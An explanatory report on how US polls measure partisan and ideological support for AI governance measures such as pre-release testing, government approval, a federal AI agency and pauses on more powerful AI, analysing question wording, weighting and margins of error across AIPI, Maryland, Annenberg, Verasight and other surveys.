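# Political ideology and public support for specific AI governance measures: what the surveys show

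## How polls measure party, ideology and support

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, standards and agreements that governments and companies use to control how AI systems are built and used. In the United States, pollsters ask the public about specific proposals, such as requiring a model to pass a government test before release, halting work on more powerful systems, limiting the publication of a model's trained parameters, and creating an international agency. They usually split the answers by party, because two parties dominate American politics, the Democrats broadly on the left and the Republicans broadly on the right. These surveys have given rise to the claims that the public agrees on AI rules across party lines and that political leaders are far more divided than voters. Both claims depend on how a poll sorts people into parties, whom it reaches and how it words the question.

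Poll results also depend on who pays for the poll. Universities run some of the polls, including the University of Pennsylvania's series, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the University of Maryland's, reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). News organisations run others, and Fox News (2026) had a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly direct its May survey. Groups that favour regulation often sponsor polls, including the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whose 35-question survey of June 2026 appears in AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). Industry groups commission polls too, as they did during the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) rules in *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) require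 pollsters to name the sponsor and, if the money came from elsewhere, the original funder. A sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything, by choosing which proposals and arguments respondents see.

### Party, ideology and the party gap

Party identification is the party a respondent claims or leans towards. Pollsters have to ask about it because American parties have no dues-paying members. The polling company YouGov uses the usual wording, "Generally speaking, do you think of yourself as a ...?", and the answers include Democrat, Republican and Independent. It then asks everyone who chose neither party which of the two they feel closer to. Those who name one are called "leaners", and some pollsters leave them out when they report party identification.

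Counting independents who lean towards a party as partisans makes both parties' groups much larger. In Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2026), 29% of US adults call themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans, but with leaners the shares are 47% and 43%. Pew counts leaners as partisans because their views and behaviour are much closer to those of the party they lean to than to those of independents who lean the other way. YouGov's figures on President Trump's job performance broadly support this, though leaners resembled strong partisans more closely among Democrats than among Republicans. Among Democratic leaners, 92% strongly disapproved, compared with 93% of strong Democrats, while only 37% of Republican leaners strongly approved, compared with 68% of strong Republicans. Including leaners therefore adds less enthusiastic people to the Republican group, at least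 on that question.

AI polls differ in how they classify independents who lean toward a party. AIPI asks about leaning but still counts leaners as independents, who make up 305 of its 1,007 respondents. Annenberg counts leaners with the parties, which leaves only 157 independents among its 1,320 respondents.

Polls measure ideology separately from party, by asking people to place themselves on a left–right scale or, in the United States, a liberal–conservative one. Ideology and party overlap imperfectly. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that, on average in 2025, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, while 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative.

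Most AI polls report results by party but not by ideology. AIPI breaks its answers down by party, 2024 vote, gender, race, education and age, and Annenberg by party, age and use of AI. Some polls do report ideology. In the Fox News survey of December 2025, for example, liberals were more likely than conservatives to want slower AI development (Balara, 2025). But for most measures, the evidence on "ideology" is evidence on party, and it does not show whether moderate and liberal Democrats want different things.

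The party gap is the percentage of Democrats who support a measure minus the percentage of Republicans who do, so a positive gap means more support among Democrats. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of +22 percentage points. In AIPI's June poll, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans backed government safety testing of AI models, a gap of −9.

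A gap near zero between Democrats and Republicans doesn't show how much support a measure has, since both parties could be at 80% or both at 30%. The gap also leaves out independents. When the Program for Public Consultation asked about mandatory tests for AI programs that make decisions about people's lives, 81% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans were in favour, a gap of −3 points, compared with 63% of independents.

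### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

In a probability-based panel, such as the one Annenberg uses, the pollster recruits people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all the residential addresses in the country (AAPOR, 2022). Because each person has a known chance of being invited, statisticians can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. Participation can still be low. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 92% of the panel members invited to a January survey answered, but that the response rate was 3% once Pew counted everyone who had refused or dropped out at an earlier stage.

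Opt-in panels consist of volunteers, who typically sign up online for small rewards. They are cheaper, and much AI polling relies on them. The Program for Public Consultation bought its sample from several opt-in suppliers, YouGov maintains its own panel, and AIPI used unnamed web panels without claiming random recruitment. According to Pew Research Center (2020), opt-in samples tend to include too many Democrats, too many people who live alone and too few parents. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, which checked surveys against 40 benchmark variables, ranked opt-in internet panels last for accuracy.

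Polls also differ in the population they sample. Annenberg and the Program for Public Consultation sample all adults, Fox News samples registered voters, and AIPI samples likely voters. Likely voters are the narrowest group, and pollsters have to predict who belongs to it. In AIPI's sample, 95% said they had voted in 2024. Such a poll mostly excludes people who pay little attention to politics and may never have thought about AI policy.

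After collecting responses, pollsters weight them to correct for differences between the sample and the population. Suppose that half of a sample has a university degree but only 35% of the population does. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.3 (65 divided by 50), so the weighted sample matches the population on education. Polls do this for many traits at once. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the questionnaire behind the Maryland results, the weights range from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent can count eighteen times as much as another.

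Some pollsters also weight by party or past vote, and they disagree about the target. In *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, the polling analyst Morris (2026) describes one option, a three-year running average of Pew's party figures. The choice of target can shift a poll's national total considerably. It matters less for the party gap, because giving all Democrats more weight doesn't change the percentage of Democrats who support a measure.

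Weighting has a price. When a few people count for a lot, the result jumps around more from sample to sample, as if the poll had interviewed fewer people. The design effect expresses this as a ratio: the variance of the weighted estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. With weights $w_i$ and $n$ respondents, the usual approximation is

$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

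The design effect equals 1 when all respondents are weighted equally, and 1.09 in the education example. Langer Research Associates, the polling firm behind the online calculator *MoE Machine*, gives an example with a design effect of 1.5, where 1,000 interviews provide as much information as 667 and the margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 3.8. The firm adds that many published polls understate their margin of error because they leave out the design effect.

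### Four ways of asking

In a support-or-oppose item, respondents say whether they favor a single proposal: "Do you support or oppose a law that makes AI companies submit new models to a government laboratory before release?" (This example and the three that follow are invented.) Some pollsters add a sentence from supporters and one from critics, as AIPI generally does for policy proposals. Only some offer "not sure" as an answer, which affects comparisons between polls. If a fifth of respondents choose it, support will look lower than in a poll that makes everyone pick a side.

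A forced choice puts two positions side by side: "Which is closer to your view? The government should test AI models before release, or companies should test their own." It shows which of two things people prefer, and the answer depends heavily on the second thing. AIPI's respondents chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, yet only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. (AIPI allowed "not sure" even here, so its choices are not strictly forced.)

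A public consultation survey gives respondents information and arguments about a proposal before asking whether they favour it. In a survey about a testing law, for example, they might read how companies test their models now, then rate the arguments that an untested model could cause a disaster and that testing would hand the lead to foreign rivals. For its testing proposal, the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire alternates five arguments in favour with five against and asks how convincing each one is. Respondents then rate the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10 before saying whether they favour or oppose it. Experts from both sides of the debate review the text beforehand.

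The first argument for testing convinced 83% of respondents at least somewhat, and the first argument against it convinced 60%, so many must have found merit in both rather than simply picking a side. These surveys measure opinion after a fairly long briefing. Their results may be a better guide to considered judgement than snap answers are, but they describe people who have read more about the subject than the general public has.

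In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two made-up policies, then do it again with a new pair. One policy might have a federal agency inspect AI companies and impose fines, while the other might leave inspection to an industry body that can withdraw a company's permission to operate. A computer sets each feature at random, so across thousands of choices the other features balance out and the researcher can isolate the effect of one. If policies with a federal inspector are chosen 54% of the time and policies with an industry inspector 46%, the federal inspector raises a policy's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points. Repeating the calculation separately for Democrats and Republicans shows which features divide them. The experiment cannot show whether a majority wants any such policy, because respondents have to choose one even if they dislike both.

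### How large a party gap has to be

A poll's headline margin of error applies to the whole sample. The gap between two parties has a larger one, because it compares two much smaller groups and both estimates carry error. In an example from Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a sample of 1,067 has a margin of 3 points, but a subgroup of 160 within it has a margin of 8.

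AIPI's June 2026 poll interviewed 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If $p_D$ and $p_R$ are the shares of each party that support a measure, and $n_D$ and $n_R$ the numbers interviewed, the 95% margin for the gap under simple random sampling is

$$M = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{n_D}+\frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R}}$$

A gap smaller than $M$ is one that chance could plausibly produce even if the parties did not differ. Near 50% support, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for both parties:

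$$M = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{362}+\frac{0.25}{339}} = 1.96 \times 0.0378 = 0.074$$

That is about 7 points, before any allowance for weighting. AIPI does not publish a design effect, but its stated margin of 4.2 points implies one. A simple random sample of 1,007 would have a margin of $1.96\sqrt{0.25/1007}$, or 3.09 points. Margins grow with the square root of the design effect, so

$$\text{deff} = \left(\frac{4.2}{3.09}\right)^2 \approx 1.85$$

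Adjusting for weighting multiplies the 7.4-point margin for the gap by 1.36, the square root of 1.85, which gives about 10 points. When support is near 80%, $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.16, and the margin is 5.9 points unweighted and about 8 weighted. AIPI's gap of −9 on safety testing, where support is around 60%, is slightly smaller than the weighted margin of about 10 points.

This assumes that weighting explains all of the difference between 4.2 and 3.09, and that it affects each party as much as the whole sample. The same calculation for Annenberg, with 643 Democrats, 515 Republicans and a published design effect of 1.67, gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points on the gap between the parties when support is near 50%. Annenberg's margin is smaller partly because it counts leaners as partisans, which enlarges both groups.

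In a poll like AIPI's, sampling error on the gap between the parties is about 10 points either way, so a measured gap of 5 points is compatible with anything from −5 to +15. It proves neither a partisan divide nor agreement. A change in the gap between two such polls would have to reach about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2) before it clearly exceeded chance. In a poll with twenty questions, about one would show a statistically significant gap at the 95% level by chance even if the parties held identical views.

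The formula also assumes random selection, which opt-in samples lack. Langer (2026), in a talk to pollsters, quoted AAPOR's judgement that a margin of sampling error for such a sample is "misleading". AAPOR's current rules allow a measure of precision only if the pollster explains the statistical model behind it. The 10-point margin is best read as a rough minimum. Pew puts the real error in a typical poll estimate at about double the stated margin, once refusals, gaps in coverage and poor questions are included. Some of this error would cancel out of a party gap if it distorted Democrats' and Republicans' results equally, but it may not. Averaging four independent polls of AIPI's size would halve the sampling margin to about 5 points, but would not remove a bias that all four shared.

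## Government testing, approval and licensing before release

Polls on checking AI models before release cover several different rules. The mildest requires a company to publish the results of its own safety tests. Stricter versions add independent reviewers or government testers. Under any of these rules, a company could still release a model after alarming results. To prevent that, the government needs either the power to block models it judges dangerous or a rule requiring its approval before release. Only the approval rule prevents a release when officials take no action. Licensing is a type of approval rule that requires developers to get official permission to build or release certain models. Creating a new agency is a separate question, because an existing office could do the work and a new agency might not have the power to block models.

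Headlines often merge these measures. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* described the University of Maryland's proposal as a government-designed test "to ensure that AI models are safe", but the university's poll had asked about software that decides who gets a loan, a job or an insurance payment. Someone who wants a bank's software checked for racial bias may have no view on whether the government should test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for their ability to help with bioweapons.

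### AIPI's eight questions on oversight

AIPI's June 2026 survey asked about pre-release review of frontier models in more ways than the other polls did. AIPI sponsored the survey and wrote the questions, and TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports the results, says the web panels were opt-in panels from Cint Exchange. AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It also cites a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of its questions word for word and got similar results. This provides some reassurance about the panel, but not about AIPI's choice of questions.

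The report groups eight questions as "framings" of federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78% across them. The party figures below come from the full tables AIPI published with the report.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced choices** | | | | |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 74% | 62% | +12 |
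| Formal review, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Government-led standards, or company-led | 62% | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| **Support or oppose** | | | | |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal safety review | 65% | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Government safety testing | 59% | 56% | 65% | −9 |

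On every question, a majority of each party chose oversight. The smallest majority was the 56% of Democrats who backed government testing.

The range from 59% to 78% is harder to interpret because it reflects both the wording of the eight questions and real differences between the policies they describe. The 78% chose mandatory safety measures over no regulation of AI developers, an option that drew 8%. The 59% backed an existing arrangement in which companies let government experts test their models for national security risks. The bill that drew 71% would make companies test their own models, and the question left out what would happen if a model failed.

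A cleaner test would give random halves of the sample different wordings of one proposal. AIPI mentions such split-sample experiments in describing its methods, but the tables show about 1,007 answers to each of the eight questions, so everyone apparently answered all of them. Respondents who had already backed one kind of review may have backed the next to stay consistent.

### Formal review with and without an alternative

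AIPI asked about formal review twice, and the results by party differed between the two versions. In the support-or-oppose version, respondents read that some White House officials were considering an executive order to create a more formal safety review for the most advanced models. They also read that supporters compared such models to other products that affect public safety, and that opponents warned of red tape. Support was 64% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans.

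In the second version, respondents had to choose between light-touch oversight, in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in mainly after something goes wrong, and a formal government review before wide release. This time 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose review. Democratic support was therefore 12 points higher than Republican support, after being 2 points lower in the first version.

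Chance is unlikely to explain either the 12-point gap or the 14-point change between the two versions. With the weighting adjustment worked out earlier for this poll, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 9 points. The margin on the change would be about 13 points at these levels of support if the two versions had been asked in separate polls. It is probably smaller here because the same people answered both questions, and a person's two answers tend to be correlated.

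Nearly all of the movement was among Democrats, whose support for review rose by 12 points, while Republican support barely changed. In the first version 24% of Democrats opposed formal review, but in the second only 15% chose the light-touch option. Some Democrats may have disliked a review set up by President Trump's White House but still preferred a government review to letting companies check themselves. This is a guess, because AIPI didn't ask people why they answered as they did, and the questions also differ in other ways.

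The same pattern runs through all eight questions. More Democrats than Republicans chose oversight in each of the five forced choices, by an average of 9 points. In the three support-or-oppose questions, Republican support was higher by an average of 4 points. When people are grouped by their 2024 vote, which also sorts many of the independents, Harris voters favored oversight more than Trump voters by an average of 13 points in the forced choices and 2 points in the other three questions. The difference between formats is 13 points by party and 11 points by vote.

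The most likely reason is that most of the forced choices set government against companies or against faster innovation, and American parties have long disagreed about how far to regulate business. A support-or-oppose question leaves people to imagine the alternative. Support for government testing was also nearly the same among 2024 Harris voters (60%) and Trump voters (61%), which casts doubt on the −9 as a sign that the right is more supportive.

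Press coverage mostly left out the alternative. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA Today article, reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans "would support" a formal review process, without mentioning light-touch oversight. The AI Policy Institute's chart of party differences does the reverse, including the version with a 2-point gap and leaving out the one with a 12-point gap. Both sets of numbers are accurate, but someone who saw only one would get the wrong idea of how the parties compare.

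AIPI also claims that the widest party gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. Its own tables contradict this. Five policy questions have wider gaps:

- formal review against light-touch oversight (12 points);
- a focus on safety review against a focus on AI opportunity (12);
- a ban on new local data centres against data centres with no AI rules (14);
- the same ban against data centres with AI rules (15);
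- a temporary ban on more powerful AI against no regulation (17).

On all five, more Democrats than Republicans chose the stricter option. AIPI itself reports the data centre figures, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans, a few pages before the claim. The claim does hold for the items that asked respondents about a single proposal or statement. But AIPI's heading for these results, "partisan differences are negligible", is too strong for the survey as a whole.

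Respondents differed more by age than by party. Support for the bill requiring safety tests did not differ by party, but 83% of people aged 65 and over supported it, compared with 46% of those under 35.

### The Maryland series, 2024 to 2026

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has asked about government tests three times, so its surveys are the best available record of how opinion has changed. The tests would apply to what it calls decision-making AI. Respondents were given examples such as a bank's loan software, a program that decides who qualifies for food stamps, and a utility's system for allocating electricity in a shortage. The government or an approved outside body would check that a program followed regulations, protected data and was free of unintended bias. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use". This approval rule is stricter than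 most of what AIPI asked about, but it applies to a different kind of AI.

The Program for Public Consultation published the results of three surveys. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the first, of 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the second, of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports the third, of 2,509 adults in February 2026. Each cell below gives Democratic support, Republican support and the party gap.

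| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | 88%, 76% (+12) | 81%, 84% (−3) | 82%, 78% (+4) |
| Audits of programs already in use | 82%, 74% (+8) | 78%, 82% (−4) | 77%, 73% (+4) |
| Training information for the government on request | 81%, 67% (+14) | 76%, 77% (−1) | no figure |
| New federal AI agency | 81%, 68% (+13) | no figure | 85%, 79% (+6) |
| Labels on deepfakes | 85%, 83% (+2) | 81%, 83% (−2) | 88%, 89% (−1) |
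| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 86%, 83% (+3) | 78%, 83% (−5) | 83%, 85% (−2) |

(A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or recording that passes for real. The 2024 survey also asked about banning the distribution of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, which 87% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans favoured. Congress passed such a ban in 2025.)

National support for tests hardly changed, from 81% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. But between 2024 and 2025, Democratic support fell by 7 points and Republican support rose by 8, so Democrats went from 12 points more supportive than Republicans to 3 points less. If each party made up about two fifths of each sample, the margin of error for a change in this gap is about 6 points before weighting, far less than the 15-point change. In 2026 the gap moved back by 7 points, which may be noise because it is close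 to that margin, and weighting would widen the margin.

The change of president between the first two surveys is a plausible cause. Joe Biden was in office for the first and Donald Trump for the other two, and people may think better of a government test when their own party runs the government. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) documents a reversal of this kind. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

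The differences among the Maryland items fit this account. The gap moved by 12 to 15 points between 2024 and 2025 on tests, audits and training information, all of which give officials something to inspect or judge. It moved by 4 and 8 points on the two deepfake rules, which leave less to official discretion. The 2026 survey fits less well, because 82% of Democrats backed the test and 85% backed a new agency even though Democratic confidence in the government was low that month.

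Between the first survey and the second, Maryland also switched panel suppliers and began sampling all adults instead of only registered voters. It's hard to see why either change would lower Democratic support and raise Republican support at once, but either could have contributed.

Respondents in 2026 also probably had no briefing, unlike those in the first two surveys, which were full public consultation surveys. The 2026 release quotes only short descriptions of the proposals, and it mentions briefings as a feature of the earlier surveys, from which Maryland picked questions about proposals that both parties had supported. If the 2026 respondents had none, the results suggest that the briefing made little difference to final support. In 2025, 79% favoured the test after reading ten arguments, and in 2026, 78% favoured it after reading a sentence or two. Other changes between the surveys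 could have hidden an effect.

### How firm the Maryland majorities are

On the 2025 questionnaire's acceptability scale, where 5 out of 10 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the test above 5. A larger share, 79%, went on to favour it, so a good many of the supporters must have been lukewarm. Among independents, 52% rated the test above 5 and 63% favoured it.

Republicans were more convinced than Democrats by each of the five arguments against the test. The gap was widest for the claim that the market will solve the problem because companies have no interest in harming their customers, which convinced 66% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. The claim that federal bureaucrats would write their own bias into the tests convinced the most people, including 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. But between 77% and 86% of Republicans also found each argument for the test convincing, and they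 ended up slightly more in favour of it than Democrats did.

Republicans may have given these answers because they worry about government but worry more about AI, and so support testing. Maryland's director, Steven Kull, interprets the answers of the public as a whole this way. Or some respondents may tend to agree with whatever they have just read, in which case part of the 84% reflects that tendency rather than support for testing. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a campaign against testing would find a receptive audience among Republicans.

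In 2025, support for the test was 74% among people in the most Republican states and 85% among people in the most Democratic ones, an 11-point difference in the opposite direction from the party gap. Each group is about a quarter of the sample, roughly 300 people, so the margin of error on the difference is between 6 and 7 points before weighting. Maryland does not explain the difference. Because of it, the 2025 result is weak evidence that conservative parts of the country want testing more.

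For 2026 Maryland also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts with competitive elections. Support for the test ranged from 65% to 88% among Democrats and from 69% to 91% among Republicans. A district sample of 400 might contain 150 members of a party. With support near 80%, the margin of error for that group would be about 6 points before weighting. Chance alone would spread the results widely across 39 places, so the highest and lowest results are weak evidence of local opinion. The more informative finding is that support stayed above 60% in both parties in all 39.

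### What happens without a "not sure" option

Support for pre-release checks seemed to differ between polls taken within days of each other in June 2026. AIPI found 71% support for the bill requiring safety tests. The polling company Verasight found 89% support for requiring companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share for requiring them to publish safety test results.

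Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults from a panel the company recruited through random mailings, random text messages and online advertising. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports similar support in both parties, with 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans backing independent review, and 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans backing publication of test results.

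Much of the 18-point difference between the polls probably comes from their answer options. Verasight's four choices on these items were strongly support, support, oppose and strongly oppose. AIPI offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Opposition was nearly the same in the two polls, at 13% for AIPI's bill and about 11% for Verasight's independent review.

A rough correction is to drop the undecided from AIPI's result:

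$$\frac{71}{71+13} = 0.845$$

Among AIPI's respondents with an opinion, 85% supported the bill. Using this figure assumes that undecided respondents, if pressed, would split in the same proportions as everyone else, which nobody can check. If that assumption is about right, the missing option accounts for roughly 14 points of the 18-point gap. The remaining 4 could come from differences between the samples, the argument against the bill that AIPI included, or a preference for outside reviewers over companies testing their own models.

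Answers to other questions in the Verasight survey suggest that many respondents were unsure. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% chose "I'm not sure". Asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The 89% figures likely include many people who had never thought about the matter and found support the more natural answer.

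Leaving out a "not sure" option may also overstate opposition among independents. On AIPI's bill, 69% of independents were in favour, slightly fewer than in either party, but only 9% were opposed, compared with 15% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. The remaining 22% were undecided. In Maryland's 2025 survey, where almost nobody is recorded as undecided, 37% of independents opposed the test. The surveys asked about different things and may define independents differently, but some of the independents counted as opposed in Maryland may have been unsure.

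The party gap is less sensitive to excluding undecided people, as long as both parties have similar numbers of them. Without them, support for AIPI's bill is 83% among Democrats and 84% among Republicans, a gap of −1 instead of 0. On government testing, the gap would grow from −9 to −12 because more Democrats than Republicans opposed it outright.

### Blocking, approval and licensing

Verasight also found that 81% of adults, including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans, would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk".

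Republican voters gave almost the same result in May 2026, when the polling company Morning Consult questioned 750 of them for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Morning Consult asked whether, if national security experts had found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat in a new AI system, the government should be able to delay its release until the risks had been addressed. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 81% said yes, 8% said no and 10% were unsure.

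In both questions the danger is already established, so respondents don't have to consider false alarms, long delays or officials who block a model for political reasons, which are what opponents of such powers worry about. The results show that Republicans have no general objection to the government stopping a product it knows to be dangerous. They are much weaker evidence on whether Republicans would want every advanced model to need government approval before release.

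ARI's earlier questions may have raised the figure too. Before the item on delay, respondents had answered questions about terrorists exploiting AI, Trump's own call for safeguards and whether "Big Tech" should police itself. On required testing, ARI's poll is probably no more favourable to regulation than AIPI's, although its figure is higher. ARI found that 71% of Republicans wanted the law to require independent security testing, while 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% no testing standards. When AIPI asked respondents to choose between required and voluntary review, 62% of Republicans picked required review, but 14% were not sure, an answer ARI didn't offer on this question. Excluding those who were not sure, AIPI's figure is 72%.

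Evidence on public support for approval is more limited. AIPI's closest question was in an earlier poll, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Respondents chose between no regulation and a package that combined mandatory safety measures with approval from a government board before deployment. They preferred the package by 73% to 7%, with 74% of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. In June 2026, mandatory safety measures without the board beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Adding an approval board therefore seems to reduce support only slightly, and the 5-point difference is small enough to be chance. But in both cases the only alternative was no regulation, which few people want, so respondents did not have to choose between a board that could refuse permission and a rule that only required tests.

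ARI tried to separate support for review from support for approval. Among the Republicans it surveyed, 50% chose a safety review process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines, 41% chose a rule that the government must approve AI systems before release, and 9% chose neither. But the FDA's process ends in approval or refusal, so the first two options overlap, and the 50% who chose the first can't be counted as opponents of approval.

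Comparisons with medicine also appear in AIPI's forced choice on formal review and in Maryland's briefing. They give people a familiar and probably popular model of a government check. None of the three pollsters mentioned that drug approval can take years.

There appears to be no published American poll with a question explicitly about licences for AI developers and results broken down by party. The nearest substitutes are the results on approval boards and Maryland's tests, which both concern the release of a finished product. A licence could also apply earlier, to a company's right to train a powerful model, and opinion on that could be quite different.

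In 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre that favours breaking up the big AI companies, found that 62% of Americans supported a federal agency to regulate the use of AI (VPA 2023). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found higher support, at 74% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. The agency described in its surveys would monitor AI programs, define best practices, advise on policy and enforce regulations that Congress or the executive had adopted. The agency would not have a general power to license models, so support for it doesn't show support for licensing.

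The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already tests advanced models under agreements with several companies, but a future president could abolish it. In a June 2026 AIPI survey, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported making the center permanent by law. Among independents, 57% were in favor, 13% were opposed and 29% were not sure.

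## Pauses, slowdowns and bans

Slowdowns, pauses and bans would delay or stop the development of more powerful AI models, whereas testing and approval rules let companies keep building them as long as the models pass. Some pollsters ask whether AI is developing too fast, without proposing a remedy. Some ask whether the country should develop AI carefully or race ahead. Others ask about pausing development or banning systems beyond a given level of power. Support ranges from about 20% to above 80% depending on the question, and the party gap ranges from nearly zero to more than 20 points.

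### Pace and caution

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said "too slow", and most of the rest said the pace was about right. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. If each party made up about two fifths of the sample, the 22-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 6 points after weighting, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

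The timing may have widened the gap. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump was resisting on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. But Annenberg had found a gap of the same size in the summer, when it asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats may answer both questions more harshly because they are judging how things are going under a Republican president.

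The parties differ less over some goals of AI policy. About 8 in 10 adults, with similar shares in both parties, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. Only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, so roughly a quarter of Republicans must want human control to be a high priority without objecting to the speed.

People who think AI is developing too fast may also disagree about what should be done. Someone may think it is arriving too fast for workers to adapt, and want retraining programmes instead of a halt. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority in March said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by the speed and still be pleased about it.

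Few people who want AI to slow down want it to stop. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. The United States can slow down and stay ahead of China only if it has a lead to spare or China slows down too, but people can express both wishes in a survey because they don't have to choose between them.

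CBS News adds that people's general optimism or pessimism did not closely follow partisanship. This need not conflict with the 22-point gap AP-NORC found a week later, because AP-NORC's question was about pace. Neither report gives earlier results for the same question, so the two surveys can't show whether the September calls for a slowdown changed anyone's mind.

In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for AIPI, 72% wanted to slow the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. A year later, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, concluded from the organization's polling that voters did not see stopping AI as an option, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, which covered another AIPI poll.

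Careful development has even more support. In December 2025, Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives chose the careful approach, though Democrats and liberals were more likely to do so. The article gives no percentages by party or ideology, so it doesn't show how large these differences were. Balara also reports that in a May 2026 Fox News survey, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans made protecting the public interest the priority.

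The party gap on caution can disappear when the careful option appeals to national security. In the June 2024 AIPI poll that TIME covered, the "careful controlled approach" meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The alternative was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In each party, 75% chose the careful approach. Republicans who worried most about China could choose it without setting that concern aside.

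About 80% of respondents in the Fox News survey chose careful development, while 64% in AP-NORC's said the pace was "too fast." The surveys were nine months apart and covered slightly different populations, but the difference makes sense because a person who finds the current pace about right can still prefer careful development to fast development. Respondents could give either answer without supporting a law that would stop a company from training its next model.

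### A ban against two alternatives

In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters about a law that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until further research had proved that they would be safe. The proposed ban is both a pause and a limit on power, with no fixed end date.

Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The questions differed only in the alternative offered and a word or two in the description of the ban.

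| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban, when the alternative is no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | +17 |
| Temporary ban, when the alternative is mandatory standards | 21% | 26% | 18% | +8 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% | 84% | 83% | +1 |

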